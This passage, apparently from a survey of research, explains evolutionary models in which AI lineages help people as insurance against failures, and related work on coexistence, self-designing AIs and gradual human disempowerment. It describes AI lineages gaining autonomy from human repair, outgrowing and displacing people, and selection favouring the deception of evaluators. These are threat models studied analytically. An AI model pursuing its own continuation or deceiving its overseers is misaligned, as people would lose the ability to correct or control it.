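A lineage with a higher value eventually outnumbers one with a lower value by any given factor. Lo and Zhao take this result from work by Brennan and Lo on how selection shapes behaviour when a whole population faces the same risk.

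### The aligned share that grows fastest

Without rewards in normal cycles, a lineage with aligned share *f* has a growth factor of *m*(1 − *fc*) in a normal cycle. After a failure, its growth factor is (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* + *frH*, where *r* stands for 2*s* − 1, the difference between an aligned instance's chance of human restoration and a self-directed one's. Raising *f* slightly makes the failure less damaging and every normal cycle slightly worse. At the best share, these two effects on long-run growth are equal:

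*p* × *rH* / [(1 − *s*)*H* + *A* + *frH*] = (1 − *p*) × *c* / (1 − *fc*)

Solving for *f* gives

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/*r*

If the result is negative, the best share is zero, and if it exceeds 1, the best share is 1.

Lo and Zhao call *p*/*c* the hedge, which is larger when failures are more common or helping is less burdensome. They subtract leakage, (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r*, because some human help reaches instances that did nothing to earn it. They also subtract substitution, (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/*r*, because a lineage that can restore itself needs less human help.

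With a failure probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy | Autonomous capacity as a fraction of human capacity | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

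Even in the most favourable case, only one in five instances helps people, and small departures from that case remove most of the help. If people make mistakes 5% of the time and the lineage can do a tenth as much restoration as people can, only about one in 27 instances helps.

Without autonomous restoration, the share is zero unless targeting accuracy exceeds about 0.855. With perfect targeting, it falls to zero once autonomous capacity reaches about 0.204 of human capacity. Selection can therefore fail to favour helping people even when they never make a targeting mistake and have nearly five times the lineage's own capacity to restore instances.

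At 85% accuracy, selection doesn't favour helping, even though helping raises an instance's chance of restoration from 15% to 85%. This is because a lineage that never helps still keeps 15% of its instances after a failure. If one instance in a hundred starts to help, survivors rise from 15% to 15.7%, an improvement of less than 5% that matters in one cycle out of fifty. On average, that adds about 0.09% to growth per cycle, while the effort of helping reduces growth by about 0.1%. At 95% accuracy, a lineage that never helps keeps only 5% of its instances, so the same change improves survival by 18%, which easily outweighs the lost growth.

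Lo and Zhao hold accuracy and autonomy fixed in this calculation. They then consider lineages that invest in their own restoration, AI populations that outgrow the supply of human help, people who stop putting resources into targeting, and whether the resulting help is enough for people to survive.

### Help that benefits every lineage

Butler reasoned that machines would be kind because they needed people. In Lo and Zhao's model, needing people isn't enough for selection to favour alignment. If people restore all instances with equal probability, the best share of aligned instances is zero, even if no lineage could survive without people.

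Suppose two lineages start at the same size and each grow by a factor of 1.5 per cycle. One begins to spend a tenth of its earnings on public health. The healthier human population maintains more power stations and data centres, which raises both lineages' growth by 20%. The helpful lineage now grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.62, and its rival by 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8. Both grow faster than before, but after ten cycles the helpful lineage is 35% as large as its rival.

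In the public goods game described earlier, a contributor got back less than they put in. Here the helpful lineage gets back more than it puts in but still loses ground, because selection depends on how fast it grows relative to other lineages. A lineage without rivals wouldn't avoid this problem for long, since any variant that stopped helping would become a rival.

People who restore every system alike still participate in one sense, because the systems need their work. But like Butler's attendants, who feed and repair the machines, they don't influence what the systems do. They gain influence over AI behaviour only by helping some systems more than others. This fills in a step missing from Hendrycks's discussion of reciprocity, which is that having something to offer protects people only if they can withhold it from systems that don't help them.

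### Rewards that cover the cost

Rewards in normal cycles can achieve much more than restoration alone. An aligned instance gives up a fraction *c* of its earnings but receives, on average, *rB* more in rewards than a self-directed one. If people target at all and *rB* is at least *c*, aligned instances do at least as well as self-directed ones in normal cycles and better after failures, so the fastest-growing lineage is one in which every instance helps.

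This condition resembles Hamilton's rule in biology. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can spread if relatedness multiplied by the relative's benefit exceeds the animal's loss. In Lo and Zhao's condition, *r* replaces relatedness and measures how much better people treat instances that help them. Hendrycks rejected kinship as a protection because people and AI systems have so little in common, but accurately targeted help can play a similar role between strangers.

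If helping costs 10% of an instance's earnings, the reward must be worth at least 10% of normal earnings when targeting is perfect. This minimum rises to 11% when targeting is 95% accurate, 20% at 75% and 50% at 60%. At 95% accuracy and without autonomous restoration, even a 5% reward roughly doubles the aligned share, from 0.15 to 0.31.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* applies when the rewards for helping people cover the cost. Customers can often tell whether a program has done what they asked, and they pay for it, so selection favours programs that serve them. Hendrycks's argument applies to services that nobody pays for, or that an agent can pretend to provide. Hendrycks notes that a system can spread by only appearing useful, and that people who know less than the system may reward it for telling them what they already believe.

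Clean rivers and public health benefit many people who buy nothing from the AI system that provides them. A government or charity could pay for such services, but it would need to know which systems had provided them. Otherwise *r* would be close to zero, and even generous rewards would have little effect.

### Copies that act alike

Lo and Zhao's lineages can hedge because their instances act independently. If the policy is to help 15% of the time, about 15% of instances help in every cycle, so some qualify to be restored whenever a failure comes. But copies of one model may all do the same thing, so Lo and Zhao also worked out the extreme case, in which the whole lineage either helps or doesn't in each cycle.

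Mixing then loses its advantage. A lineage that helps in 15% of cycles would have an 85% chance of having helped nobody in the cycle when it fails, so it would get little human help when it needed it. Selection favours either a lineage that always helps or one that never does, except in an exact tie.

Coordination makes the requirements for helping far stricter. With a failure probability of 0.02, a cost of 0.10 and no rewards, targeting accuracy has to be at least about 0.994, even if the lineage has no autonomous restoration. If targeting is perfect, autonomous capacity can't exceed about 0.6% of human capacity, compared with 20% when instances act independently. Within these limits, though, every instance helps, instead of one in five.

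Real lineages probably fall in between. Copies of a model work for different customers on different tasks, which should lead some to help when others don't. But developers can change the instructions for all copies at once. In Rehm's experiments, a short note on the ballot changed how most agents voted. A similar change to a model's standing instructions could shift the behaviour of most of a lineage in the same way within one cycle.

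### Failures that strike together

The value of the insurance also depends on failures hitting the whole lineage at once. If each instance had an independent 2% chance of failing, about 2% of a large lineage would fail in every cycle. Growth would then be almost perfectly steady, so the average number of successors would be the right measure.

In the earlier example with 95% accuracy, helping adds 0.9 successors in the 2% of cases where an instance fails, or 0.018 on average. It reduces successors by 0.15 in the other 98%, or 0.147 on average. Selection would therefore eliminate helping unless each instance that people restored came back as more than eight copies.

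Shared failures are plausible, since thousands of instances can run on the same weights in the same data centres. But the model requires failures so severe that every instance is lost unless someone restores it. An outage that ends when the servers restart isn't severe enough. And if a program restarts the instances from a backup without human intervention, the lineage already has some autonomous capacity.

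Lo and Zhao say they have no record of events from which to estimate how often such failures occur. A probability of 2% per cycle means one failure every 12.5 to 50 years, depending on cycle length. The estimate matters because restoration alone cannot support a share above *p*/*c*. If the probability were 0.1%, at most one instance in a hundred would help, even with perfect targeting and no autonomous restoration.

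A failure can also be deliberate, and Lo and Zhao's examples include a coordinated shutdown. People who could shut down a whole lineage and restore only the instances that had helped would create both the risk and the protection against it. At a cost of 0.10, a shutdown in one cycle out of ten with perfect targeting would be enough to favour a lineage in which every instance helps, provided the lineage couldn't restore itself.

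### Recognising who helped

Targeting accuracy combines two things that can go wrong. People may misjudge whether an instance helped, and they may fail to act on their judgement. If they act on it with probability *s*₀ and misjudge with probability *ε*, then

*s* = *s*₀(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *s*₀)*ε*

An institution that acts on its judgement 95% of the time and misjudges 10% of instances has an accuracy of 0.86. That is barely above the threshold of 0.855 in the main example, and the aligned share is about 1%. If the institution misjudges 15% of instances, there will be no help even if it always acts on its judgement.

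It is also unclear how people would target individual instances. Lo and Zhao point out elsewhere that repairing shared weights, for example with a software patch, serves every instance that depends on them. If a repair restores a whole lineage, it restores the instances that never helped people along with those that did. People could then still choose between lineages, but not between instances of the same lineage.

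Selection for helping could be stronger if people restored every instance of a lineage when its aligned share reached some minimum, and none otherwise. Suppose they measure the share perfectly and the lineage's autonomous capacity is a tenth of theirs. Helping more than the minimum brings no extra benefit, so the best share for the lineage is either the minimum or zero. With the same failure probability and cost as before, a lineage grows faster by meeting any minimum up to about 48% than by not helping at all. If people instead restored only the individual instances that had helped, the aligned share would be 10%.

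The difference comes from the threat to abandon a lineage completely, which people may not be willing to carry out. A firm whose purchasing department runs on a lineage that helped slightly too little will want it back quickly. If developers and lineages learn that people always give in, the minimum no longer has any effect. As people depend more on AI systems, it becomes harder for them to use the systems' dependence on them as leverage.

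Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of values to see how much their results depend on their choice of numbers. Failure probabilities ranged from 0.1% to 5%, costs from 2% to 50%, misjudgement from 0% to 30%, and the chance that an institution acts on its judgement from 50% to 100%. None of the combinations included rewards or autonomous restoration. Selection favoured some help in 7.9% of them.

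| What Lo and Zhao changed | Combinations with some help |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.9% |
| More frequent failures, from 1% to 10% | 24.1% |
| Cheaper help, costing 0.5% to 5% | 31.7% |
| More accurate targeting, with at most 5% misjudgement and at least 90% of judgements acted on | 48.5% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured the quantities involved and the ranges are only illustrative. Among the changes in the table, more accurate targeting made the largest difference. The original 7.9% assumes that lineages can't restore themselves at all. When their autonomous capacity was instead a tenth of human capacity, selection favoured no help in 95% of the combinations.

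## How AI independence and numbers change the outcome

The previous calculations held constant how much AI lineages depend on people for repairs and how accurately people direct their help. Lo and Zhao then let both vary, and these changes can end the help that selection had favoured.

### Paying for repairs instead of serving people

In the earlier formula, a lineage spent none of its earnings on autonomous capacity. Now suppose it has to invest earnings in that capacity, for example by buying backup hardware, and that each unit invested yields *z* units of restoration. An instance that serves people gives up a fraction *c* of its earnings and, after a failure, gets *rH* more restoration on average than one that doesn't, or *rH*/*c* per unit of earnings given up.

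Both are insurance against the same failure, so the fastest-growing lineage buys only the cheaper kind. It stops helping people altogether when

*z* > *rH*/*c*

In Lo and Zhao's example, failures occur in 5% of cycles, helping costs 10% of earnings, people target with 95% accuracy, and *H* is 1. Service then yields 9 units of restoration per unit of earnings. If investment yields slightly less than 9, about 45% of instances help people and the lineage invests nothing. If it yields slightly more, no instance helps people. The lineage gives up about 4.5% of its earnings in both cases, but in the second case the money goes to its own repairs.

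Lo and Zhao also simulated the competition directly. They started with 101 × 101 equally large types of lineage, one for each combination of 101 aligned shares and 101 levels of investment. The types then multiplied over 100,000 cycles that included 4,930 failures. No lineage changed its policy during a run. Which types outgrew the others depended on *z*, which stayed fixed within each run.

The abrupt drop is therefore a difference between worlds with different technology, and selection could take a long time to move a population from one outcome to the other. Lo and Zhao show that the expected time for a better type to catch up is at least the logarithm of its initial disadvantage, divided by its growth advantage. Suppose the yield from investment rises to 10 units, and the best investing lineage starts at a thousandth of the size of the best helping one. Catching up then takes almost 1,500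 cycles, or more than 360 years at four cycles a year. If investment yields 90 units, it takes about 63 cycles, which is 16 years at four cycles a year or 63 years at one. Developers could make the change much faster by giving every copy self-repair at once.

More accurate targeting, greater human capacity and help that takes fewer resources all raise the threshold. In the example, halving the resources needed to help would double the threshold to 18. Rewards in normal cycles, which the calculation leaves out, would make a bigger difference. If rewards replace the resources a lineage uses to help people, it loses nothing by helping and can also invest in its own repairs. This help can continue after AI systems stop depending on people, as long as people can still provide the rewards.

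### When AI instances outnumber the available help

AIs can also become less dependent on people without any new technology. Suppose people can supply only a fixed amount of restoration after each failure. As the AI population grows, each instance's share of that help shrinks, while its autonomous capacity stays the same. The ratio *A*/*H* therefore rises, and the aligned share falls.

The outcome then depends on whether the AI population could keep growing with no human help at all. Its long-run growth in that case is

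unaided growth = *p* × log(*A*) + (1 − *p*) × log(*m*)

where *p* is the probability of a failure and *m* the number of successors an instance leaves in a normal cycle. Lo and Zhao simulated one case where this is positive and one where it is negative, with *p* at 0.05, *m* at 1.5, a cost of 10% and 98% accuracy. The table scales their numbers so that people can supply a million successors after each failure and the AI population starts at 10,000.

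| | Lineage can restore half its instances | Lineage can restore 3 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided growth per cycle | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| AI population at which helping stops | 970,000 | 1.6 billion |
| Long-run result | Population grows without limit and helping ends for good | Failures keep shrinking the population, and helping returns each time |

In the first case, 48% of instances help at the start. Without a failure, the population passes 970,000 after 13 cycles, or three to thirteen years. A failure can bring the population back below that number and restore the help temporarily. But each failure only halves a large population, and two normal cycles more than make up the loss.

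In the second case, the population needs a long run without failures to reach 1.6 billion. A failure cuts a population of 2 billion to about 620,000, and human help becomes valuable again. Lo and Zhao prove that such a population can't grow without limit, but they don't prove that helping always returns.

A lineage needs very little autonomy to move from the second case to the first. With one failure in every 20 cycles, the 19 normal cycles multiply the population about 2,200 times, so a lineage that can restore one instance in 2,200 breaks even without people. Such a lineage could manage without people even if they carried out almost every repair, and observers who saw those repairs might wrongly conclude that it depended on them.

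Dilution applies to help that people have to divide up, such as spare hardware, electricity or engineers' time, but not to repairs that reach every copy at once, such as software patches. People might also expand their capacity as the AI population grows, in which case the ratio need not rise.

### Who pays for checking

Targeted help takes effort because somebody has to find out which instances served people. If the result is cleaner water or better public health, people who did no checking benefit too. Checking is then a public good, like the contributions in the games described earlier.

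Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check and those who help instances at random. Each kind passes its behaviour on to the next generation. Checkers pay a cost and get the full benefit of aligned AI activity, while the others pay nothing and miss out on a fraction *k* of the benefit. Checkers become more common only if

*k* × benefit from aligned activity > cost of checking

If everyone shares the benefit equally, *k* is zero and checkers always decline. Help from AI systems then also ends, because nobody directs restoration towards the instances that help.

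A private benefit may not keep people checking either, because it exists only if AI instances are already helping. With the earlier failure probability of 0.02 and cost of 0.10, and no autonomous capacity, instances help only if people's average accuracy exceeds about 0.855. People who don't check are right half the time, so even if checkers never make a mistake, more than 71% of people have to check before any instance helps. If checkers are 95% accurate, the minimum is 79%.

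An even larger share of people must check for checking to persist. Suppose checking is worth the effort once 10% of AI instances help. With perfect checkers, that happens when 83% of people check. If only 80% do, about 8% of instances help, so checking isn't quite worthwhile and the number of checkers starts to fall. This reduces the help from AI, which makes checking even less worthwhile. Above 83%, checking and AI help both increase until everyone checks.

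The critical share falls as AI activity affects people's lives more. If that effect doubled, 5% of instances would be enough to make checking worthwhile for the people who do it, and the critical share would drop to 77%. Growth in the effect could then save a population that starts at 80%, if it happened before too many people gave up. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, an intermediate starting share died out when the number of AI instances per person grew by about 2% per human generation, but spread to everyone when that number grew by about 22%.

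Checking is a form of human participation because it changes how AI systems behave. Here it disappears because people choose to leave it to others. Institutions such as a tax-funded public inspectorate could prevent this by making everyone pay for checking, so that no one gains by leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their two inherited types leave out such collective decisions.

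In a related calculation about people's ability to manage without AI, Lo and Zhao assume that keeping this ability reduces a person's reproduction by some fraction of the normal level, and that only people who have it reproduce in a generation when AI systems fail. Selection then favours a share of independent people equal to the probability of such a failure divided by that fraction, up to a maximum of 1. If the fraction is 0.3 and the failure probability is about 9.5% per human generation, 32% of people stay independent. If more reliable AI makes failures ten times rarer, only about 3% do. The assumption that dependent people leave no children after a failure is extreme, but a milder one would make selection favour independence even less.

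### How much help people need to survive

The aligned share that selection favours is the one that makes an AI lineage grow fastest. To see whether it is enough for people, Lo and Zhao add an equation for the growth of the human population in each human generation:

human growth = *g* + *E* × [*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*]

Here *g* is the growth people would have without AI, and it is assumed to be positive. Aligned activity adds a benefit *b*, and self-directed activity does harm *d*. Exposure *E* measures how much AI activity affects people and rises with the number of AI instances per person.

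If the AI population outgrows the human one, exposure approaches its maximum. People survive in the long run only if their growth is still positive at that point. Setting growth to zero and solving for *f* gives the share of instances that must help:

required share = (*d* − *g*/maximum exposure) / (*b* + *d*)

If exposure has no maximum, the term with *g* disappears, and the share of instances that must help depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. That share is a third when a helpful instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, and half when the two effects are equal.

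The formula for the share that selection favours does not include *b* or *d*. Competition between lineages does not adjust the amount of help to what people need, so selection can favour some help but less than people need.

With the same failure probability and cost as before, and no rewards, the requirements tighten quickly:

| Share of instances that must help | Accuracy needed if the lineage can't restore itself | Highest autonomous capacity allowed under perfect targeting, as a fraction of human capacity |
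|---|---|---|
| Any share above zero | 0.855 | 0.204 |
| 5% | 0.883 | 0.153 |
| 10% | 0.915 | 0.102 |
| 15% | 0.954 | 0.051 |
| 20% or more | Impossible | Impossible |

If people need 10% of instances to help and target with 90% accuracy, selection favours help, but not enough to meet that requirement. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population then shrinks towards zero if the AI population can outgrow it without human help. If the share of instances that help is above the requirement, both populations grow without limit. Dilution and the loss of checking can each drive the aligned share to zero, so under the same conditions either can also eliminate people.

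For each of the 400,000 random combinations of values mentioned earlier, Lo and Zhao also drew a random required share between 10% and 90%. Selection favoured enough help to meet that share in only 2.4% of combinations, compared with 7.9% for any help. More accurate targeting raised the 2.4% to 10.4%. Reducing the sacrifice involved in helping did more for survival, raising the figure to 20.1%, because it raises the ceiling *p*/*c*. A reward worth 20% of normal earnings raised the figure to 36.4%. These percentages aren't forecasts.

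The prediction that people die out depends heavily on *d*. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms human growth rather than deriving the harm from a model of production or resource use. If the harm at maximum exposure is smaller than *g*, the required share is negative, and people survive even if no instance helps them.

The equation also counts people whether or not they participate. But in this model survival often requires participation, because helping lasts only while people restore instances and choose which ones, unless it is rewarded in some other way.

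### A race between two populations

So far, the amount of human help has not depended on the number of people. Lo and Zhao next let restoration capacity rise with the human population. They also treat restoration as something like a software patch, so a growing AI population no longer dilutes it.

If lineages can also restore themselves, the human population and the aligned share of AIs affect each other. A larger human population provides more restoration relative to the lineage's own, which raises the aligned share and lets the human population grow further. If the human population shrinks, it provides less restoration and receives less help, so it shrinks faster.

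In the simulation, failures strike in 10% of cycles, helping costs 20% of earnings, people target with 98% accuracy, and the required share is 32%. Under these values, enough instances help once human capacity is nearly six times the lineage's, and none help when it is less than about twice the lineage's. People start with too little capacity, but they grow at first because there are few AI instances to harm them. They have to build enough capacity before the AI population becomes large enough to reverse their growth.

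Two simulated histories that begin in the same state show how much luck matters. Failures give people time by holding back the AI population. In one history, five failures occur in the first human generation, the aligned share passes 32% by generation 4, and the human population then grows without limit. In the other, only one failure occurs in the first generation, so AI instances multiply sooner, human growth turns negative, and the aligned share drops to zero. People won the race within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 histories with this starting point.

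These simulations assume that every AI instance adopts the best policy for its lineage at the start of each human generation. Lo and Zhao's own work on the speed of selection suggests this is unrealistic. In three other examples, with 50 AI cycles per human generation, the typical population took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to the best aligned share, longer than the ten generations in which people won about half the races. If AI systems start more helpful than selection favours, the delay protects people for a long time. If they start less helpful, the rise in helping that saves people in the first history may come too late.

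### Why complete dependence protects people

The outcome changes if lineages can't restore themselves at all. When too few instances help, the human population begins to decline. Its restoration capacity declines too, so each failure cuts the AI population more deeply. In Lo and Zhao's example, targeting is 80% accurate and 20% of instances help. A failure then leaves 32% of the AI population if *H* is 1, but only 3.2% if *H* has fallen to 0.1. With fewer AI instances per person, exposure falls and the human population begins to grow again.

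People recover because the AI systems harming them collapse first, not because those systems become more helpful. Human capacity multiplies the numbers of surviving aligned and self-directed instances by the same factor, so the highest aligned share stays at 20% however many people there are, well below the 32% that people need. Once people recover, the AI population grows back, and the cycle can begin again.

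Lo and Zhao prove that under complete dependence the human population can't shrink towards zero for good. The proof assumes that human capacity falls to zero as the population does, and that exposure has a maximum. It doesn't rule out very deep temporary declines. The model treats population as a continuous quantity that can recover from any positive value, however small, but a real population that fell to a few scattered people might not recover.

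Complete dependence on people keeps AI from displacing them entirely, but it does not make the machines kind, so it protects people less than Samuel Butler hoped. A tiny autonomous capacity can be enough for AI to grow unaided, so this protection could end while people still do nearly all of the repairs.

### Coexistence without competing AI systems

Lo and Zhao's results depend on competition between lineages, which *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) leaves out. Its model gives society a single score, which rises with safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and AI's freedom to develop, and falls with conflict. In the model, society always moves in the direction that raises this score fastest.

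Chakraborty's equations contain no rivals, so none can benefit without contributing. The strength of the mutual benefit is a fixed number, so selection can't reduce it.

Chakraborty proves that society reaches the same end state from any starting point if the forces that limit each quantity, including governance, outweigh the mutual benefit. The paper calls this state a coexistence equilibrium, but the definition requires only that the score has stopped rising, not that people are doing well.

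The simulations use a simpler version with four quantities: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. None of these is a number of people or AI systems. Chakraborty ran it from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5% led to coexistence, 40.5% to AI domination and 7.0% to a state in which neither side gains much. Because the end state depended on the starting point, the condition for a single end state can't hold in this version. The initial level of AI development mattered most, and high levels usually led to domination. The percentages are shares of the starting points tested and don't account for how likely each starting point is.

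| | Coexistence index | Domination index | Average conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Excessive governance scores almost as badly as no governance on the coexistence index, partly because the index counts AI development as a success. A reader who cares mainly about human influence might prefer the last row, where AI doesn't dominate, to the middle one.

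In both models, a good outcome depends on certain conditions, and a strong AI population can displace people. The models differ on what sustains a good outcome. Chakraborty finds that mutual benefit is stable if it stays balanced and institutions contain conflict. Lo and Zhao's analysis implies that the benefit will shrink unless the systems that provide it gain something their rivals don't.

### AI systems that design their successors

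*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) also models competition, but without a human population. Programs design their successors, which may be entirely unlike them. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people decide to give its successors.

A program's current fitness is a poor guide to how its lineage will grow. Suppose one program doubles its numbers in the first generation, but its successors only replace themselves. Another only replaces itself at first, but its successors grow by half in every generation. After ten generations, the first lineage is twice its original size and the second is about 38 times its original size. Harris therefore measures success by a lineage's average growth factor over many generations, multiplying the factors together much as Lo and Zhao do. But Harris's programs face no shared random failures, so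 they gain nothing by helping people as insurance.

In this model, fitness falls forever if every program designs a slightly worse successor. Harris proves that, under two conditions, nearly all programs end up close to the highest fitness they can reach. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants all remain identical to it. Locked copies preserve good designs while other programs produce new ones. Lo and Zhao get a similar result more simply, by assuming that lineages keep their policies and that the best policy is present from the start.

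High fitness helps people only if people reward the right things. Harris shows that if average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness, expected usefulness settles at the level that goes with the highest fitness, which could be low. If a single program can do unlimited harm, even a population made up almost entirely of the fittest programs does not guarantee usefulness.

Harris also finds that if programs gain fitness from deceiving human evaluators as well as from real ability, selection favours both. To avoid this, Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. Lo and Zhao conclude that human restrictions on AI can likewise favour pretence or evasion as well as real help, and that the effects can fade once the restrictions end.

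Harris's model gives people great influence by assuming that they control every program's chance to spread. No program in the model can earn money, buy its own computing power or run where people haven't allowed it to. A program that could do any of these things would have a source of growth that people didn't control, much like the lineages that invest in their own repairs.

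## How competition among people and firms hands work to agents

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI lineages compete with one another and people respond. But people also compete with one another, and someone who lets an AI do their work may get ahead of someone who doesn't. If enough people hand over their work for this reason, AI can take over most of a population's work without any competition between AI systems, even if the population as a whole ends up worse off.

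### Two ways of using AI

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models a population of 1,000 people who learn a skill such as writing. Some use AI as a complement, asking it for suggestions but writing the essay themselves, while others use it as a substitute, giving it a short instruction and presenting what it produces.

In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they can find:

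new skill = skill of the person copied − α + β × luck

Here α is the typical learning error and β controls how much results vary. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution, which describes the best of several attempts. Most people fall short of the person they copy, but a few do better.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the error and the variation, and that substitution reduces them more. The last two columns below follow from their formula when α starts at 1 and β at 0.5, two of the values they used.

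| | Cut in error | Cut in variation | Average user, compared with the person copied | Best of 1,000 users, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 0% | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| Complement | 20% | 5% | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| Substitute | 50% | 50% | −0.36 | +1.37 |

Substitution brings the average user closest to the person they copied, so it is the best choice for an individual. Each generation copies the best person in the previous one, so the last column also gives the rise in skill per generation. But a population that uses AI only as a substitute improves half as fast as one that doesn't use it.

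After learning, people compare themselves with someone chosen at random and may adopt that person's way of using AI. The probability of adopting it follows the Fermi rule from the cooperation models, with skill as the payoff. Zhong and colleagues also calculated the replicator dynamics for a well-mixed population, in which anyone can learn from anyone. People who used AI in either way displaced those who didn't use it. Substitution also displaced complementary use and was the only evolutionarily stable strategy.

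The variety that complementary users add works like a contribution to a public good. When one of them writes something exceptional, substitute users can copy it too, and they copy it more accurately than complementary users do. The replicator calculation measures payoffs over a single round of learning, so it includes the advantage a person gets now but not the harm to later generations.

To see the harm from substitution, the researchers simulated two separate populations 100 times each. One started with 10% complementary users and the other with 10% substitute users, while everyone else started without AI. Median skill was initially higher in the substitute population, but the complement population overtook it after 18 generations. The two kinds of users did not compete within the same population. If they had, substitution would have spread.

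The formula suggests that the complement population would have been ahead by the second generation if everyone had used AI from the start. It probably took longer because most people in the substitute population still worked without AI at first, and the substitute users could copy their exceptional results.

### When variety matters less

The long-run advantage of complementary use depends on the skill. In the supplement to their paper, Zhong and colleagues derive the condition under which a complement population improves faster:

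extra cut in variation / extra cut in error > α / [β × (0.577 + ln *N*)]

where *N* is the population size, and "extra" means how much further substitution goes than complementary use. In the example, the left side is 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, and the right side is 0.27, so the condition holds easily.

The condition fails for a skill that is hard to learn and in which people's results vary little. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.08 raises the right side to 1.67. Skill then declines from one generation to the next in all three cases, by 0.40 without AI, 0.23 with complementary use and 0.20 with substitution. Handing the work to AI is then better for the group as well as the individual.

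Better AI could have the same effect. Substitution cut variation by 50% in the original example, but if it cut variation by less than about 13%, a substitute population would improve faster than a complement one. The researchers cite evidence that language models make people's writing more alike, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested the long-term process they model. They also hold the AI's effects fixed throughout the simulation, although developers may find ways to restore variety.

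### Groups that learn mostly from themselves

The researchers then divided the 1,000 people into three groups. One group started without AI, one with 10% complementary users and one with 10% substitute users. People learned the skill only within their own group, but could sometimes adopt a way of using AI from another group.

In one illustrated run, people looked to their own group 85% of the time and to the whole population 15% of the time, and complementary use became dominant in all three groups. Substitution took over when the researchers removed the boundaries between groups. Across 100 runs with different settings, complementary use spread reliably only when people looked to their own group more than 90% of the time. At that level, fewer than about one encounter in 15 was with an outsider, because the whole population includes one's own group.

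The boundary gives the complement group time to build its advantage before substitution arrives. By then its members are more skilled than outsiders, so outsiders copy them. The result also held with ten groups.

In the 100 runs, complementary use cut error by 20% and variation by 50%, while substitution cut error by 30% and variation by 75%. If α and β start at 1 and 0.5 as before, skill grows by 1.07 per generation with complementary use, 0.24 with substitution and 2.74 without AI. Even with complementary use, people lose most of the progress they would make on their own. Substitution's advantage for an individual is also much smaller than in the earlier example, 0.03 compared with 0.17, so a larger advantage might require stricter boundaries.

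Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organisations and training a variety of specialised models. Real companies may struggle to stay that separate, because they hire one another's staff, and a buyer who sees a rival's purchasing agent succeed can often buy the same agent.

Like most of the cooperation models, this one keeps the number of people fixed. A person who presents an AI's essay as their own still fills the role of writer but contributes little to the result. An employer who notices this may stop paying a person to fill that role.

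### From one firm to a whole society

In *What we're doing here*, Cotra considers a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions, the "obsolescence regime" that Astobiza warned of. In this regime, people who rely on human judgement can't compete with people who rely on AI, so a company with a human chief executive loses to one run by AI.

A company can become unable to use people long before AI can manage without them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen. Their debate is partly about robots and tacit knowledge, the skills that people have but can't fully write down. Even if Lee is right, firms might need people only for a few physical jobs and leave every important decision to AI.

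In purchasing, competition could push firms to hand negotiation to agents. If one firm's agents start closing deals overnight, suppliers whose human staff reply the next morning would lose business, so they would buy agents as well. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this self-reinforcing dependence, because once AI-managed operations set the pace, everyone needs more AI to keep up. Each firm would have been happy to keep its human negotiators if the others had kept theirs.

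The human buyers then find other work or retire, and nobody trains replacements. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that people who hand more and more functions to AI could lose their understanding of how civilisation works. Once nobody knows the buyers' job, switching off the agents would stop the deliveries. A government that wanted people to do the buying again would have to accept shortages while they learned how.

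Kulveit and colleagues extend this process beyond the economy. They describe gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small replacements, without any AI system planning to seize power. Governments have depended on people to work, pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers. If AI supplies the revenue and does the work, a government has much less practical reason to respond to people, and may do less to stop firms from replacing them. As AI systems produce more of a society's culture, that culture could make the change seem normal or desirable.

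According to Wilbin, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argues that citizens who make no economic contribution could influence the state only through activism, demanding a larger share of what AI produces. Governments that restricted civil liberties might then have an advantage over democracies that had to satisfy millions of full-time activists.

The argument assumes that AI can do most of the work more cheaply and that those who decline to use it will lose out to competitors. It also assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need people, and that people will fail to stop the process while they still can. The objections below are to different premises, so one can succeed even if the others fail.

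Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to estimate when human capacity would be lost. In this model, governments repeatedly divert experts from long-term problems to visible crises, and delegate more decisions to AI as expertise disappears. In the simulations, human capacity falls below the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people can contest AI decisions and neglected problems get guaranteed attention. The model assumes that capacity becomes too expensive to rebuild once it falls below some threshold. The irreversibility therefore comes partly from this assumption, and the time estimates are only as reliable as the chosen rates of decline.

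### Armies and the cost of holding back

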